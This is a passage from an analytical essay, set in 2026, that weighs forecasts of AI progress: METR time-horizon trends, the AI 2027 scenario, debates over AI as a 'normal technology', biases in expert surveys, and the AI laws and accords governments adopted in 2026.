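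That had not clearly happened by autumn 2026. Extrapolating from February with the three doubling times gives a horizon of about 25, 37 or 62 hours for early September, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that Astra's horizon is about a working week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A working week, taken as 40 hours, is closest to the middle prediction. But the figure is second-hand and METR had changed its tasks again, so this is only a rough check.

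### Tasks longer than 16 hours

In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. As of January, it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had used estimates for the rest. A working month is more than ten times the 16-hour limit, so the first column of dates in the table relies on extrapolating well beyond what METR could then reliably measure.

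The doubling time looks fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, although the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an 89-day doubling time, a horizon error of that size shifts a forecast date by about three and a half months, much less than the choice of window does.

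Equal multiples of time may also not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through that easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which could have made progress look faster than it was. But this cannot explain the pace since then. METR's estimates rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 12 hours a year later, doubling roughly every three months.

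On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements based on much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) also reports that measuring these abilities has become harder. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), exponential improvement continued for some capabilities, but models did worse at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

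### Whether everything rests on one exponential

O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, made the sceptics' argument before METR published its chart. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, he traced much of the urgency about superintelligence to a single recent trend, in which more data and computing power produced better AI. He pointed out that machine learning has had many short-lived trends. He added that good training text might run out, investors might stop paying, and further progress might need new breakthroughs.

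Three years later the trend has not ended, though O'Shaughnessy was partly right about why it might. Companies did need more than additional text and chips, and they turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason before they answer. His example of self-driving cars, which he said had yet to pay off despite huge investment, is less convincing now, because by 2025 Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities.

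Other sceptical forecasts failed sooner. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of MATH, a test built from high-school competition problems. Its creators thought larger models alone would not be a practical way to solve it. Professional forecasters expected modest gains by June 2022, but models had reached 50% by then, above the top of the forecasters' range. By 2024 they scored over 90%. METR's judgment tasks suggest that O'Shaughnessy's doubts about unfamiliar situations have held up better.

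The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used to study the research loop, can help test his criticism because it does not measure task length. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by around 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year is equivalent to one doubling every four months, which is close to METR's own recent figures.

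The forecasts therefore rest on several curves, but these are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models and rely mostly on tests that a computer can mark. If skill at such tests carries over poorly to other work, all the curves will overstate AI's progress in that work.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and METR spent eleven weeks at the company checking it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI-assisted research caused most of the speed-up, but says that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the ratio. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the result. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*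 adds that the acceleration is clear only if one counts models Anthropic has not released. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once in early 2026 and otherwise kept the same pace.

Expert panels can consider evidence that extrapolated trends leave out, and they give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with strong records, published estimates in June 2026. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for the forecasters.

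The institute says that recent results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress on benchmarks. That is a reason to expect earlier dates for AGI, but it does not show how much earlier, because the institute's definition of AGI requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and many of those occupations depend on kinds of judgment that benchmarks do not measure.

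### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two co-authors published in April 2025, assumed faster-than-exponential growth. In its chart of time horizons, each doubling takes 15% less time than the last. If the first takes four months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.9, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 27 months (4/0.15). This is hyperbolic growth, as in von Foerster's model. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within months.

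*AI 2027* was only a few months early in its forecast of how long a task AI models could complete. Its chart put the 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, at four hours by the end of 2025. Naam's chart of METR's data shows Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. In August 2025, progress had seemed further behind the scenario. The best model scored about 75% on a standard coding test, while the scenario had projected 85% for that month, and a commenter on tdo's page called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the curve.

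AI 2027 graded its own predictions for 2025 in February 2026 and found that the numerical measures had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If that pace continued, an event the scenario places in March 2027 would happen about a year later.

Lifland and his colleagues revised their forecasts again in November. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying that his median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" had moved from about 2030 to 2027. He and his colleagues now thought that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Their largest source was METR's study of Anthropic. The study may well justify a large update, but the forecast was never very firm if it moved three years mainly because of one heavily censored report.

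### Real research tasks

Naam thinks all these charts overstate what AI can do at work. Using figures Google and OpenAI published about their own research, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts that convert capability scores into METR horizons are 41 and 33 times too high by comparison, and the original *AI 2027* curve is more than 100 times too high. The gap is partly because METR's testers were new to their tasks and took longer than a specialist would. He estimates that this explains at most a tenfold difference, which is not the whole gap.

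He also argues that AI is improving much more slowly in real use. Here the answer depends on the success rate one chooses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through the middle of those two ranges gives these horizons:

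| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are rough because they lie far below the range of the data. Still, the same agents could be quickly gaining the ability to complete long tasks some of the time while becoming dependable only slowly. The success rate also varies with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

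How much reliability matters depends on who checks the output. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus contrasts a researcher, who can keep the successes and discard the rest, with a company whose AI answers customers directly and needs 95% to 99.9% reliability. If checking a piece of work takes a fifth as long as doing it, an agent that succeeds half the time reduces human work to 70%, with 20% spent on checking and 50% on redoing the failures. If checking takes half as long as doing the work, the same agent saves nothing. Work that requires judgment is often slow to check, so high success rates matter most in the work where METR finds models weakest.

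### From task length to courts and treasuries

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely it is to take over. METR agrees that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. METR's test tasks resemble a newcomer's work and come from a few technical fields. They are also tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that cannot be scored automatically.

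Even if AI models reached a time horizon of a working month, that alone would not imply that tax revenue would fall. Firms would also have to adopt the models and use them to replace staff rather than to produce more with the same people. The displaced workers would have to be unable to find similar pay elsewhere, and lawmakers would have to leave taxes on wages and profits as they are. If any of these conditions were not met, tax revenue might hold up or even rise.

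A forecast about courts would need different premises. A model with that horizon could probably draft a long judgment, but the losing side pays because the law gives a judge authority and officials will enforce the order. For AI to take over the work of judging, either a legislature would have to transfer that authority to a machine, or judges would have to sign its drafts without reading them. Judges could start doing so gradually and without a vote, but that depends on their workloads and habits, which METR does not measure.

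Aschenbrenner answers that AI only has to automate AI research, after which millions of automated researchers could solve whatever problems remain. The argument then depends on the strength of this research feedback loop rather than on the horizon curve. But he accepts that regulation and social choices could easily slow the use of AI in medicine and law.

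## 2025–2026: The dispute over which history applies to AI

Firms, hospitals and courts have to adopt a technology before it can change them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think adopting AI will take decades, as adopting electricity did. Their critics reply that AI may spread faster because, unlike electricity, it could install itself. Since 2025 historians, economists and political theorists have also argued about why people choose one precedent over another.

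### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. It may transform society, but people will stay in control of it and will adopt it gradually. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, illustrates the stages with computer programming:

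1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model.
2. Companies build the method into a product, such as an AI code editor.
3. Early adopters learn to use the product, for example to make simple apps.
4. Organisations, habits and laws adapt, and highly personalised software becomes common.

Each stage has its own limits on speed, and products take longer than inventions because they have to work reliably outside the laboratory. One of the essay's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The British magazine Prospect adds a failed forecast. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon do better, but hospitals still train them ten years later.

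The last stage is usually the slowest, because many people have to agree to change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if AI keeps improving rapidly. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, interest in their essay surged, and the two told their new supporters that they might have misunderstood it.

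They also describe their central claim, that a long chain of causes separates a new capability from its effects on society, as almost a tautology. But a long chain of causes can still unfold quickly. The estimate of decades comes from how long people took to adopt earlier technologies, so it depends on AI resembling those technologies.

### If AI can do the adapting

Aschenbrenner had already given the main reply in *Situational Awareness*. He argued that firms struggle to use today's models because employees have to redesign their work around them. The remote AI colleague he forecast could read the company's documents, join its meetings and learn the job, so it would do much of the adapting itself. It might arrive before firms had finished adapting to earlier models, so the economic effects could come in a sudden jump.

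How much time this would save depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a hospital needs four years to introduce an AI system: two for staff to redesign records and procedures, one for a regulator to review the system, and one for negotiations with insurers and unions. If AI did the redesign a hundred times faster, the process would still take a little over two years.

New firms could avoid some of the remaining delay. A software company that starts with AI agents has no old procedures to redesign, and it could take customers from firms that have them. A new hospital, however, would still need a licence. Regulators could speed up their reviews by letting AI make the decisions, but giving AI part of the state's work would itself be the kind of institutional change that people fear.

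Testing in the real world also takes time. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate between Cotra and Narayanan, discusses products such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, which have to encounter real failures to learn from them. Developers must wait for the data, and customers may not want products tested on them. This is a serious limit for cars and medicine, but it matters less for programming, where a computer can run thousands of tests overnight.

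The writer Scott Alexander disputes the claim that AI will spread slowly in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He also considers self-improving AI central to the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it, because they think a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

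Narayanan and Kapoor's most specific prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that there is no reason evolution would have made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant teams of people with training and software, whose abilities are not fixed by biology.

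Later evidence on persuasion weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity need not be against a donor's interests, so the result does not strictly refute the prediction. But it suggests that trained people are further from the limit of persuasion than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

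### How far AI has spread

People who think AI is spreading unusually fast often point out that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that curious people will try any app that everyone is talking about, and that the number had only doubled a year later. Growth then picked up again, and OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

Their better evidence concerns how much people use AI and for what. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to estimates in their original essay. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, often for routine work such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

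One of their examples also shows that a barrier to adoption can disappear quickly. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Users had to choose these models from a menu until GPT-5 began choosing automatically. Use of the reasoning models then rose dramatically, without any organisation having to change its procedures.

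Newer figures show AI adoption rising faster than its measurable benefits. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in a little under five years, or in under three if it keeps growing by the same proportion. Electric motors took roughly two decades to go from less than 5% of factory power to half. But motors' share of power measures how much work they do, while a firm may count as an AI user even if it only uses a chatbot to draft a few letters.

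Large companies are further ahead in adopting AI agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were using agents at scale or expanding their use, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. But software releases rose by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, because writing code is only one step towards a product that people want.

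AI may already be reducing employment for some workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but it did not find the same problem across the labour market.

So far, the figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than they fit a sudden transformation. But they can't refute Aschenbrenner's reply, because it concerns systems that can take over a whole job, including the checking and reorganising that people still do. A comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would be a better test than the number of firms using AI, because it would need little help from its users.

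### Electricity as the only precedent

The economist Paul Krugman accepts that electricity is a good comparison for AI, because it helped economists understand why computers took so long to raise productivity. But in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026), he objects to relying on it so heavily and gives equal weight to two other episodes. One is the productivity boom after the Second World War, which radical new technologies did not cause. The other is the boom from computers and the internet, which ended disappointingly early.

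If AI follows the pattern of electricity, the largest gains will come once firms have rebuilt their work around it, but if it follows that of computers, the gains may fade after about ten years. American productivity growth rose by about one percentage point during the computer boom. Over ten years, a rise of that size would make output per hour about 10% higher than it would otherwise have been, which is valuable but far too small to overturn the labour market.

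Output per hour in American business grew by about 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1973, without AI. A return to that rate would therefore not prove that AI was responsible, and even if it lasted, it would be compatible with ordinary wage labour.

Krugman expects less from history than many forecasters do. In *The Economics of Technological Change*, he writes that past technological progress can't be used to predict what will happen next, but provides context for judging economic scenarios.

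### Transformationalists and sceptics

The political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini think much of the disagreement is about history rather than technology. They distinguish transformationalists, who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, from sceptics, who doubt it. Each position has a strong and a weak form.

| | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | Transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil) | Transformation is likely but not certain (Bostrom) |
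| Sceptics | Nobody can usefully predict technology in the long run (the philosopher Margaret Boden) | Long-run prediction is possible, but transformationalists use the wrong model (Modis) |

Modis and Kurzweil, who hold weak forms of the opposing positions, both think a curve can describe the long history of technology, though they disagree about when growth will level off. Strong sceptics reject the use of such curves. Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

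Fisher and Severini identify three questions that they think science cannot settle:

- Can a machine be intelligent, and could people tell if it were?
- How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Will innovation outpace the bottlenecks that slow it down, keep level with them or fall behind?

They are probably right about the second question, but the first matters less for institutions than they suggest. An employer thinking of replacing an accountant cares whether the software does the accounts correctly, and wages could collapse even if no one agreed that machines truly understand anything. Economists can at least partly answer the third question by measuring how much research each improvement takes. Those measurements can show that a forecast has the wrong growth rate, though they don't reveal the distant future.

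Fisher and Severini are more convincing when they describe how much the strong transformationalists have to prove. Anyone who claims that transformation is inevitable has to be certain about every question on the list, while a reasonable chance of transformation is enough to justify preparing for it.

### Did the surveys smuggle in the singularity?

Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments in *Superintelligence* and relied on surveys of experts instead. He concluded that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century and might lead to superintelligence soon after. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of the experts already believed in the singularity. If so, Bostrom brought back the assumptions he had rejected and made them look more scientific.

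The survey shows some evidence of selection bias. Only 31% of the people who received it responded, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by its organisers. People who expect AGI are more likely to attend a conference about it and to fill in a questionnaire. Bostrom and his co-author, the philosopher Vincent Müller, acknowledged this problem.

They reported results for four groups separately, so readers can see how much it mattered. The dates below are the median estimates for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The last column gives the median chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years.

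| Group | Replies | Human-level AI | Superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI and its effects | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% |

The most-cited researchers expected human-level AI in 2050, ten years later than people at the AGI conferences did, so Bostrom could have reached his mid-century date without counting the AGI enthusiasts. AI researchers in the much larger 2023 survey gave a similar date.

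The criticism is stronger for superintelligence. Respondents from the AGI conferences put the chance at 90%, while the most-cited researchers put it at 50%, and the first group was large enough to raise the overall figure. The step to superintelligence also depends most on Good's and Vinge's ideas about self-improving machines.

Fisher and Severini do not show why the experts gave the answers they did. A researcher might have chosen 2050 because of Kurzweil's charts or laboratory progress, or because it is a round number. To establish that belief in the singularity shaped the answers, someone would have to ask the experts for their reasons. The survey shows only that AGI enthusiasts affected one result a great deal and the other much less.

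### Who benefits from inevitability

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that forecasts of superintelligence are a way to gain power. He says company leaders warn of a dangerous machine and then present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it. Investors fund the race, and governments hesitate to regulate companies they expect to win it. Meanwhile, people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant algorithmic surveillance, get less attention.

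He points out that forecasters have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since at least the mid-twentieth century. In his view, that time frame is convenient because it justifies investment now while postponing accountability.

O'Sullivan gives good reasons to check what companies say, but a forecast can be both profitable and correct. Some forecasters also had nothing to sell. I. J. Good, for example, proposed the intelligence explosion half a century before anyone could invest in an AGI company.

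Awkwardly for his argument, superintelligence becomes more likely if belief in it attracts money, chips and talented researchers. Fisher and Severini similarly argue that rivals who think AGI is inevitable will hurry to build it first. A forecast that helps to cause what it predicts is still accurate. However, belief does less to fulfil forecasts about institutions, because investors can buy more computing power far more easily than they can buy the replacement of courts or tax systems.

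### Analogies that console

In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) criticises people for turning to history at all. He argues that people facing uncertainty tend to choose precedents with reassuring endings, which they leave unstated. For example, people who mention fascism or the nuclear arms race know that fascism was defeated and that governments managed the arms race. He fears that such comparisons hide how new the present situation is.

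Tooze had made a related complaint in *What times are these?*, about a Berlin meeting on crisis at which speakers drew on old promises such as municipal socialism. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, likewise attributes their essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. Electricity does fit Tooze's description, since factories changed and people became richer while parliaments and courts survived.

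But whether a claim is comforting or profitable doesn't determine whether it is true. Even if people compare AI to electricity because they find it consoling, that doesn't show that AI will spread differently. Some popular precedents are also far from comforting. Bostrom compares workers to horses, and Kokotajlo has compared AI to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. The sounder lesson from Tooze is to check whether each precedent's outcome depended on conditions that no longer hold.

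Tooze contrasts AI with the Manhattan Project, which the American government ran and could have stopped without disturbing the stock market. Today private companies build AI with enormous borrowed sums, and investors have staked much of the economy on their success. Tooze concludes that greed and financial engineering now drive a dangerous technology. A government that stopped AI development would risk a financial crash, so states may have the legal power to restrain AI companies but be reluctant to use it.

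### What governments did in 2026

Governments did act in 2026. California's transparency law, which took effect on 1 January, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Illinois enacted a law on audits of AI developers.

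The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord under which the companies accept internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

| Measure | As adaptation | As weakness |
|---|---|---|
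| EU enforcement powers | A regulator can inspect models and impose large fines | The powers arrived more than five years after the Commission proposed the law |
| California's transparency law | Officials learn about dangerous incidents early | The largest fine is $1 million per violation |
| Illinois's audit law | Outside checks become a legal duty | Congress could override a single state's law |
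| White House accord | Leading rivals accept common standards | A company can break its promise without a legal penalty |

A week before the Commission gained its new powers, the EU gave companies more time to meet other duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk uses of AI will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. Supporters could call the delay a sensible correction, since regulators need workable standards before they can enforce them, while critics could say the EU gave way to industry.

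The critics' best evidence that legislatures cannot keep up with AI is the timing of the EU's AI law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and legislators had to add the rules for general-purpose models later. Between the proposal and August 2026, METR's time horizon would have grown roughly 900-fold if it doubled every 196 days, its average rate since 2019.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that law has to keep up with the use of AI, which grows much more slowly than its capabilities. This is a good answer for AI in hiring or medicine, where harm begins when someone uses the product, but a poor one for a system that could cause harm while its developer is still testing it. Incident reports and audits are more useful for such a system because they apply to developers before most customers use it.

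Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and become more resilient, meaning better able to respond to harms nobody predicted. Both measures suit people who disagree about superintelligence. By 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor were working on a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*. They object to drastic measures against superintelligence, but a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that this objection does not extend to laws against existing harms such as deepfakes.

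Both sides could have predicted that governments would pass some laws, so the laws are weak evidence for either. Governments' responses to companies that refuse to comply will be more informative. Yahoo gave in to a French court partly because it had assets in France, and an AI company that sells to Europeans is vulnerable in the same way. If the Commission fined such a company and forced it to change a profitable model, it would be hard to call the state weak. Tooze's account would look right if officials found a serious violation but didn't act because they feared a stock market crash, even if every law remained in force.
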